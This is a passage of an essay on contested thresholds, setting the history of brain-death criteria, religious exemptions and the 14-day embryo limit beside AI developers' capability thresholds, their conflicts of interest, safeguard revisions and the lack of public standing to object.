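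AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of organ procurement organisations, stresses that the patient's own medical team determines death, independently of the donation. But with NRP, the surgeons who want the organs also place the clamps that keep the donor dead by blocking blood flow to the brain. The Harvard rule applies only until death is declared, so it doesn't cover this step. An independent doctor who monitored the donor's brain for blood flow, and could stop the operation, would come closer to serving the rule's purpose.

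The network also had an interest in the outcome. In a letter to HRSA, OPTN (2024) had described itself as "generally supportive" of new techniques that might increase the number of organs. Supporting such techniques is its job and doesn't mean that the board misjudged the danger, but it is a reason to want public comment before such a board decides. The recommendation against paralysing drugs may be the most useful part of the policy, because it stops a surgical team from hiding signs that something has gone wrong.

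### Why AI developers gain when a model falls short

A transplant surgeon has more donors when more patients count as dead, and a drug company has more customers when more people count as ill. An AI developer, by contrast, usually gains by finding that its model has not crossed the threshold, because if the model counts as dangerous, the company has to delay a release, pay for safeguards or refuse some customers.

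The size of this incentive depends on how much of the possible harm the company would bear. Society gains from safeguards that cost C when the probability of the loss L they would prevent is above C/L, but a company that would pay only a share s of that loss gains financially only when the probability is above C/(sL). Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. Society would gain from them once the probability passed 0.5 per cent, but a company that expected to pay 5 per cent of the loss would wait until it reached 10 per cent. This incentive can matter even if everyone at the company is honest, because when staff disagree about a doubtful result, one answer will be much more welcome than the other.

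A developer also has reasons to announce that its model is dangerous. Doing so advertises the model's power to customers and investors, and may encourage governments to regulate competitors. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on evidence it could have disputed, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that Claude Opus 4 needed them. These decisions are evidence that developers will not always deny reaching a threshold. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if the finding meant stopping for a year, because OpenAI released Astra two days after giving it the rating.

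### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

A developer that admits to crossing a threshold can still weaken the safeguards this triggers. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it for Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect a model's weights against theft by most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It already excluded state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic. The May change, version 2.2 of the policy, also excluded what the company called sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with even temporary access to the systems that process the weights.

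Anthropic described the change as minor. There is a reasonable argument for it, since stopping a trusted engineer with legitimate access is one of the hardest problems in security, and the standard was aimed at thieves with moderate resources. Anthropic also kept some protection against insiders, such as requiring a second person to authorise access to the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the change was small. Outsiders did not know how many employees had access to such systems, and he thought they could be a large share of the company. If he was right, the revised standard left out many of the people best placed to steal a model.

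It is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May. If it could, the revision gained the company little, and waiting would have been wiser. If it could not, the revision spared it a choice between delaying Claude Opus 4 and admitting its security fell short of its policy. A hospital that dropped one of its tests for brain death a week before using the rest on a possible donor would face the same suspicion, even if the test was unnecessary. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive, but Anthropic could have avoided the doubt by making the change months earlier or applying it only to later models.

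### Clauses about competitors

A company can also write the exception in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they allowed themselves to relax safeguards if a competitor lacked comparable ones. They argue that strict safeguards at one developer achieve little if an attacker can use another developer's model.

A simple example shows where this argument is right. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, each company's safeguards stop an attacker nine times in ten, and the attacker tries all five. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If one company has no safeguards, the attacker always succeeds, so each of the other four can truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards would make no difference.

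But if all four drop their safeguards and the fifth company later adds some, the attacker still succeeds every time by using one of the other four models. No company can improve this alone, although all five together could restore the 59 per cent. The clause therefore makes sense for a single company at a given moment, but it is bad policy for the industry. It would do less damage if it also required the company to restore its safeguards within a fixed time once the competitor had caught up.

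OpenAI's conditions for using its clause help somewhat. Outsiders can check whether it has announced a change, and perhaps whether its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. They can't easily check its judgement that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also decides whether the competitor's safeguards are comparable to its own, even though it gains by finding that they aren't and may know little about how they work.

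### What would reduce the conflict

The closest thing to the Harvard rule would be to keep the people who launch a model out of the decision about whether it has crossed a threshold. The assessors should report to someone other than the head of the product, and their pay should not depend on the launch date. A hospital can separate the roles more completely, because the doctor who declares death gets nothing from the transplant, while an AI company's safety staff may own its shares. Outside assessors avoid this conflict of interest only if they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute is in a better position, though it still needs the developer to give it access to the model in time.

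Outside review is worth less when the reviewers can only comment. The theologian on the Harvard committee had doubts about its report, but the committee published it anyway. A reviewer who can delay a release is harder to ignore, but a developer has good reason to fear giving that power to someone who loses nothing by using it. A fixed limit on the delay, say thirty days unless the reviewer finds a specific fault, would protect both the reviewer and the developer.

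Disclosing interests takes little effort, and Moynihan and colleagues could not have done their study without it, but it is a weak remedy by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed this incentive than when they kept it secret, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI company's interest in its own models is already well known, so disclosing it would add little.

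Fixing the test in advance does more, because it prevents a company from choosing a convenient result. Suppose a model is above a threshold, and each of four tests has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly placing it below. A company that chose one test beforehand would get a reassuring result 20 per cent of the time, but if it ran all four and picked the most favourable, it would get one 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Astra fell below the warning score on one of its four biology tests. OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology, but a company that wanted to avoid that classification could have cited that one score.

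Medical research has tried this remedy by requiring researchers to register in advance which result they will judge a treatment by. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After the requirement began, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still, the size of the drop suggests that honest researchers also benefit from having less choice about which result counts.

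AI tests go out of date too quickly for a company to keep the same ones for years, but it can commit to a set of tests, and to what each result would mean, before it starts to evaluate a particular model. After that, it should be able to make a requirement stricter at once, but a looser one should apply only to models whose training starts after the company announces it. People will sometimes disagree about whether a change is stricter or looser, as they do over the organ rules, which Lynch presents as added protection and some critics fear will speed up the use of NRP. An outside reviewer could decide those cases.

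Of these remedies, the delay on looser rules would burden a developer least and be the easiest for outsiders to check, since they would need only two dates. In May 2025, Anthropic could still have removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard.

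## Objectors, exemptions and public trust

A delay before looser rules take effect would stop a company from moving a threshold to suit a model it is about to release, but it would not help anyone who thinks the original threshold was in the wrong place. Families who reject brain death have gone to court, asked hospitals for more time and, in one famous case, taken the patient to a state with a different law.

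### Jahi McMath

On 9 December 2013, surgeons at Children's Hospital Oakland in California operated on the throat of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl with sleep apnoea. She bled heavily that evening and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but the lack of oxygen had badly injured her brain. Two doctors examined her over the next few days, and the hospital declared her dead on 12 December. On 15 December it told her family it would stop the ventilator the next morning.

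Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, believed as a Christian that Jahi was alive as long as her heart was beating. The family was also angry about how the hospital had treated them. Project Syndicate's *When Do We Die?* quotes a senior doctor there as telling them, "She's dead, dead, dead." It can't have helped that this was also the hospital where the operation had gone wrong. The family hired a lawyer, Christopher Dolan.

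Judge Evelio Grillo ordered the hospital to keep the ventilator on and asked Paul Fisher, the head of child neurology at Stanford, to examine McMath. Fisher's examination and a scan of blood flow to the brain confirmed the diagnosis. On 24 December Grillo ruled that she was dead, but he left the ventilator running for the time being.

The family then wanted surgeons to put a breathing tube through her neck and a feeding tube into her stomach so that she could be moved safely. Children's Hospital Oakland (2014) refused because it did not consider surgery on a dead person appropriate medical practice. A facility near Los Angeles would not take her because its doctors did not want to treat a dead body. On 3 January 2014 the lawyers agreed that she could leave, and the coroner issued a death certificate giving the date of death as 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jahi McMath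 case muddies an already agonizing subject* (2014). Two days later the hospital released her to the coroner, who released her to her mother with the ventilator still attached.

Winkfield took McMath to New Jersey, where the law lets people refuse a declaration of brain death on religious grounds. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021), a medical case report, describes her as "statutorily resurrected" there. Her condition had not changed on the journey, but doctors now treated her as a living patient in a coma. New Jersey's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes, paid some of her costs, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Judge opens door for lawsuit over girl declared brain dead*. In 1981 the President's Commission had imagined the reverse case, a patient who went from alive to dead when an ambulance crossed a state border.

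In October 2014 Dolan asked the California court to reverse its finding. The petition, published in part by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, cited brain scans, electrical activity on an EEG, the start of menstruation and responses to spoken commands. The finding stood, and the family then sued for malpractice. The suit gave both sides a financial interest in whether she was alive, because California capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, but a living patient could also claim the cost of many years of care.

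The hospital could not get the malpractice case thrown out. The California Court of Appeal rejected its petition in *UCSF Benioff Children's Hospital Oakland et al. v. The Superior Court* (2016). In 2017 the trial judge, Stephen Pulido, relied on Alan Shewmon, who had concluded from family videos that McMath was alive. The following April, in *Spears v. Rosen* (2018), Pulido proposed a separate trial on whether she was a "person" who could bring a claim. If she met the legal definition of brain death, she could not sue for her own injuries.

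No court decided the question. McMath died on 22 June 2018 of bleeding caused by liver failure, according to Dolan's *Jahi McMath Has Died In New Jersey* (2018). The family dropped the malpractice case that September. She has two death certificates, one from each state, dated four and a half years apart. Law professor Thaddeus Pope includes both in his archive of the case, *Jahi McMath*.

*The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* argues that her diagnosis of brain death was a false positive even though the doctors followed the guidelines, and that four EEGs and the blood-flow scan were also misleading. If so, the case is a more serious problem for the tests than most reported errors, because no skipped step would explain the error. But the evidence that she responded to commands comes largely from witnesses and home videos, and brain-dead patients can twitch. Her growth and puberty are not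 conclusive either, since the boy TK also grew without any brain.

McMath may also have improved slightly. Brain injury comes in degrees, and a patient just below the line for brain death may not differ much from one just above it. If so, the doctors were right about her condition in December 2013 but wrong that it was irreversible. Such improvement would rarely be seen, because hospitals usually stop the ventilator within days.

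### New Jersey's exemption

Governor Thomas Kean of New Jersey vetoed the UDDA because it made no allowance for religious objectors. A state bioethics commission then argued that the definition of death is partly a choice society makes, and that accommodating a small minority's beliefs mattered more than uniformity. The legislature accepted this argument in 1991.

The *New Jersey Declaration of Death Act* bars doctors from declaring brain death if there is reason to believe that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The evidence can come from medical records, a relative or anyone else who knows the patient's beliefs. The patient is then legally alive until the heart and breathing stop. Insurers may not deny coverage solely because of these beliefs, which matters because few families could pay for intensive care themselves.

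Son and Setta (2018), in *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, contacted 53 hospital chaplains and heads of ethics committees to find out how often families use the exemption, and interviewed 18 of them. Five of the 18 knew of cases at their hospitals, totaling about 30 to 36 in five years. Nobody knew of a refusal. The true number of cases is probably higher, because hospitals kept no records and most of the people contacted did not take part. About a fifth of those asked had not heard of the exemption.

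With continued support, the body survives for about eight days on average after a diagnosis of brain death, so 36 patients would need roughly 290 days of care over five years. That is not much for a whole state. But McMath alone lived for more than 1,600 days after her diagnosis, mostly in an apartment, so a few long cases could require more care than all the others combined.

### Accommodation in New York, California and Illinois

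New York considered an exemption and rejected it. In its 1986 report, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law acknowledged that the state often makes exceptions for religion, such as letting relatives object to an autopsy. But it thought that whether someone is alive was too basic a matter to vary with belief. It also worried about where exceptions would stop, since a person who thinks life ends with consciousness could ask to be declared dead earlier as reasonably as an Orthodox Jew could ask to be declared dead later. One member, Rabbi J. David Bleich, did not join the recommendations. The Task Force asked hospitals to accommodate objectors where they could, and state rules now require hospitals to have procedures for this.

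| State | What the hospital must do | Is the patient legally dead after the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Not declare brain death against the patient's religious beliefs | No, until heart and breathing stop |
| New York | Have written procedures for "reasonable accommodation" of religious or moral objections | Yes, once doctors declare death |
| California | Continue the ventilator for a "reasonably brief period" and make reasonable efforts to meet religious and cultural concerns | Yes |
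| Illinois | Let staff consider the patient's religious beliefs when they document the time of death | Left to hospital policy |

California's period is the time it takes to gather the family at the bedside. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, the hospital must also consider other patients who urgently need care, and the section doesn't let a family sue if the hospital gets this wrong. The Illinois General Assembly's *Time of death; patient's religious beliefs* is one sentence long and does not mention the ventilator.

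"Reasonable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so courts may have to decide what it means after the fact. In January 2019 a New York court considered the case of a Mr Nakar, whose family wanted a later date on his death certificate. Medical Futility Blog's *Reasonable Accommodation of Religious or Moral Objection to Brain Death* (2019) explains that many New York hospitals have policies allowing 24 to 72 hours of ventilation after doctors determine death. The court held that it would have been reasonable to delay the declaration itself, possibly until Mr Nakar's heart or lungs stopped. It also suggested that the hospital should have respected the family's objection to testing. The hospital had tested him the day after an ethics consultation that resolved nothing. Read broadly, the ruling could give New Yorkers much of what the Task Force had refused them.

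The Neurocritical Care Society's *“Reasonable Accommodation” After Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2026) cites a review of 331 hospital protocols. Nearly 80 per cent did not cover how to handle an objection, which left staff to decide for themselves. Among the rest, the time allowed ranged from less than a day to however long the heart kept beating. The American Academy of Neurology recommends 48 hours.

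### Whether people should be able to opt out

The Academy's 2025 position, as NEJM Clinician summarises it, is that doctors have no ethical duty to keep supporting a body after death, and no legal duty outside New Jersey. On this view, death is a biological fact that doctors can determine, and accommodating a family's objection for a long time may give them false hope, delay their grief and mistreat the dead. Intensive care beds are also scarce, an argument a Washington hospital made in 2008 about Motl Brody, a 12-year-old boy from an Orthodox Jewish family. His heart stopped before a court could rule.

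The biological argument against exemptions depends on the claim that brain death is a matter of fact, which the history of the criteria does not support very well. Experts disagree about why the loss of brain function is death, and some defenders of the line, such as Truog, defend it as a moral choice. It is harder to refuse an exemption from a moral choice than from a fact. A family that rejects brain death may understand the diagnosis and still disagree about what it means.

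Exemptions would also affect few patients. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), in *By Statute or by Common Law?*, put brain death at about 2 per cent of hospital deaths in the United States and less than half a per cent of all deaths, and only a small share of the families involved object. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also report the argument that an exemption can reduce mistrust and prevent lawsuits, and that families who use it may still decide to stop the ventilator later.

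New Jersey's exemption protects only religious beliefs, which is an odd limit. One of the five hospitals in Son and Setta's study reported an exemption for nonreligious reasons, so at least some doctors seem to interpret it broadly. *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* proposes instead that everyone have the same definition of death but that families be allowed to decline the tests for any reason. US courts have disagreed about whether doctors need consent. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, courts in Virginia and Nevada held that they did not, while courts in Montana and Kansas required it for the apnea test.

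A narrow exemption for both religious and secular objectors, with some limit on the use of scarce beds, seems better than repeated court cases. It works because one person's exemption has little effect on anyone else. If a family in Newark rejects brain death, a family in the next room can still accept it, donate organs and hold a funeral.

### What happened when people stopped trusting the experts

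Japan's first heart transplant helped to delay the country's acceptance of brain death for decades. The surgeon Juro Wada performed it in Sapporo in August 1968. The donor was a young man who had nearly drowned, and the 18-year-old recipient lived for 83 days. Critics questioned whether the donor had been dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. Wada's team had been involved with both the donor and the recipient, so no independent doctor could answer convincingly. Prosecutors investigated and dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence.

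Surgeons in Japan did not resume transplanting hearts from brain-dead donors until 1999. A government commission endorsed brain death in 1992, but a minority of its members dissented. In 1997 parliament passed a compromise law that let doctors treat a brain-dead patient as dead for transplantation only if the patient had agreed in writing to both the diagnosis and the donation, and the family did not object. Fewer than a hundred brain-dead people became donors in the thirteen years before a looser law took effect in 2010.

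Many Japanese people had religious or cultural reasons to doubt that a warm body was dead, and the Wada case gave them a concrete reason to doubt the doctors as well. The compromise resembles New Jersey's exemption, except that people had to opt in to brain death instead of opting out.

Britain's loss of trust was much shorter. In October 1980 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast *Transplants: Are the Donors Really Dead?*, which featured American patients who had recovered after doctors had taken them for dead or dying. None of them would have met the British criteria, but viewers could not easily have known that. Kidney donation fell and took more than a year to recover. Jennett, Gleave and Wilson answered the programme in *Brain death in three neurosurgical units* (1981), which reported on 609 patients diagnosed as brain dead, none of whom had recovered. That evidence would have been more useful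 if it had been published before the broadcast.

The most recent American episode concerned donation after the heart stops, not donation after brain death. In July 2025 the US health department published findings on an organ procurement organisation serving Kentucky and neighbouring areas. Investigators had reviewed 351 cases in which donation was authorised but did not go ahead. They found worrying features in 103, including 73 patients with neurological signs that should have ruled out donation. They concluded that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when procurement began.

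The investigators looked only at donations that had been called off, where problems were most likely, so these figures do not give an error rate for organ donation in general. Still, Donate Life America, which runs a national donor registry, reported that an average of 170 people a day removed themselves from it in the week after the news coverage, ten times as many as in the same week of 2024.

That number leaves out the state registries, through which many Americans sign up. It is also small, since 170 removals a day for a year would be less than 0.04 per cent of the roughly 170 million people registered nationwide. The damage from people who never register, or from families who refuse donation at the bedside, is harder to count. Someone who leaves a registry also withdraws from donation after brain death, even if a different procedure frightened them.

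### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British policymakers drew another contested line at about the same time, and were much more open about having chosen it. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 the committee recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

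The committee chose that point partly because a groove called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days. The streak marks the start of the body's layout, and once it appears the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee also wanted a definite limit that people with different views could accept, and a number of days is easy to check. It did not argue that an embryo becomes a person on day 15. Three members opposed all embryo research in a published dissent.

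Parliament then argued about it for six years. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year put a new regulator in charge of licensing it and made it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days, a limit that other countries copied.

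The open process partly explains why the limit has lasted so long. Opponents lost a vote after a long public argument, which is easier to accept than being told that the matter is technical. But the limit was also easy to obey, because for decades scientists could not keep embryos alive for anything like 14 days. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the limit.

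The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab soon came under pressure. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of research that scientists should never do. In 2024 Britain's regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which would let researchers study a stage at which many pregnancies fail. That is a real benefit, but the limit is also becoming inconvenient just as it has started to constrain research. Parliament would have to approve the change, so researchers at least can't move the limit themselves.

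### What experts and the public want from AI thresholds

No country has yet held a debate of this kind about how capable an AI model may become. The nearest thing to a consultation is a survey by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although many skipped some questions.

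| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

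The last row describes roughly what happens now in the United States, and it was the least popular of all 98 statements. The experts were more favorable to the idea that companies should contribute, which they rated 1.12. Respondents from the private sector were less keen on some outside checks. They gave 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

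The experts were less enthusiastic about asking the public. Input from the general public scored 0.66, the lowest of the six groups, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks and 1.43 for academic institutions. Some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That is a fair worry about choosing a virology test, but a poor reason to leave the public out of deciding how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable, which is closer to what the Warnock committee and Parliament had to decide.

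Anyone could also answer six open questions on an OECD website between July and October 2024. Only 45 people did, and at least three of them had also taken the expert survey. Many wanted to combine limits on computing power with other kinds of threshold, and eight stressed the need for public consultation. The answers are useful as a list of arguments, but 45 self-selected respondents can't represent the public. The expert sample was also lopsided, since about 61 per cent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France.

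Opinion polls cover more people but use vaguer questions. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the adults, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The experts were only slightly more trusting, with 55 and 53 per cent giving those answers. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. These results suggest that people would not readily accept a capability threshold just because a company or an official vouched for it, but they do not show where people would set one.

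In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than a thousand signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

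A petition doesn't show how common a view is, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. It also seems harsh to single out Anthropic for abandoning a promise that most of its competitors never made so explicitly. But Anthropic exposed itself to this reaction by making the promise. People who had relied on the old threshold felt misled when it changed, even though Anthropic had published the change and its reasons.

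### Who can object to an AI threshold

McMath's mother lost in court, but she got a hearing, an independent examination and about two weeks in which the hospital could not stop the ventilator. Hailu's father got a ruling from a state's highest court. Both parents could go to court because each decision concerned one identifiable patient, and the law recognised a parent's right to speak for that patient.

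People exposed to the risks of an AI model seldom have anything similar. To sue in a US federal court, a person generally has to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Suppose a company sets a threshold too high, and this adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. The expected loss is ten lives a year, but each of the country's 340 million people faces only a one-in-34-million chance a year of being killed. A judge would probably find that risk too remote for any one person to sue, even though the total expected loss is serious. The victims' families could sue after an attack, but the threshold would already have failed to prevent it.

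The new AI laws do little to fill this gap. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and New York's can enforce the RAISE Act, but neither law lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking it. In Europe, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. Employees have some protection if they report a danger. These people are better informed than most of the public, which is a good reason to let them object, but they were not chosen to represent anyone else.

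An exemption would not help people who object to an AI threshold either. A family can refuse the use of brain death criteria for one patient, but someone who refuses to use an AI model is still exposed to an epidemic that the model helped to start. Moving to another state doesn't help when the developer offers the same model everywhere. Because the risk is shared, an objection can succeed only by changing the threshold for everyone, as the opponents of embryo research tried to do in Parliament. For now, someone who thinks an AI developer's threshold is too high can write to a legislator, sign a statement or stop buying the product, but the developer can carry on in the meantime.
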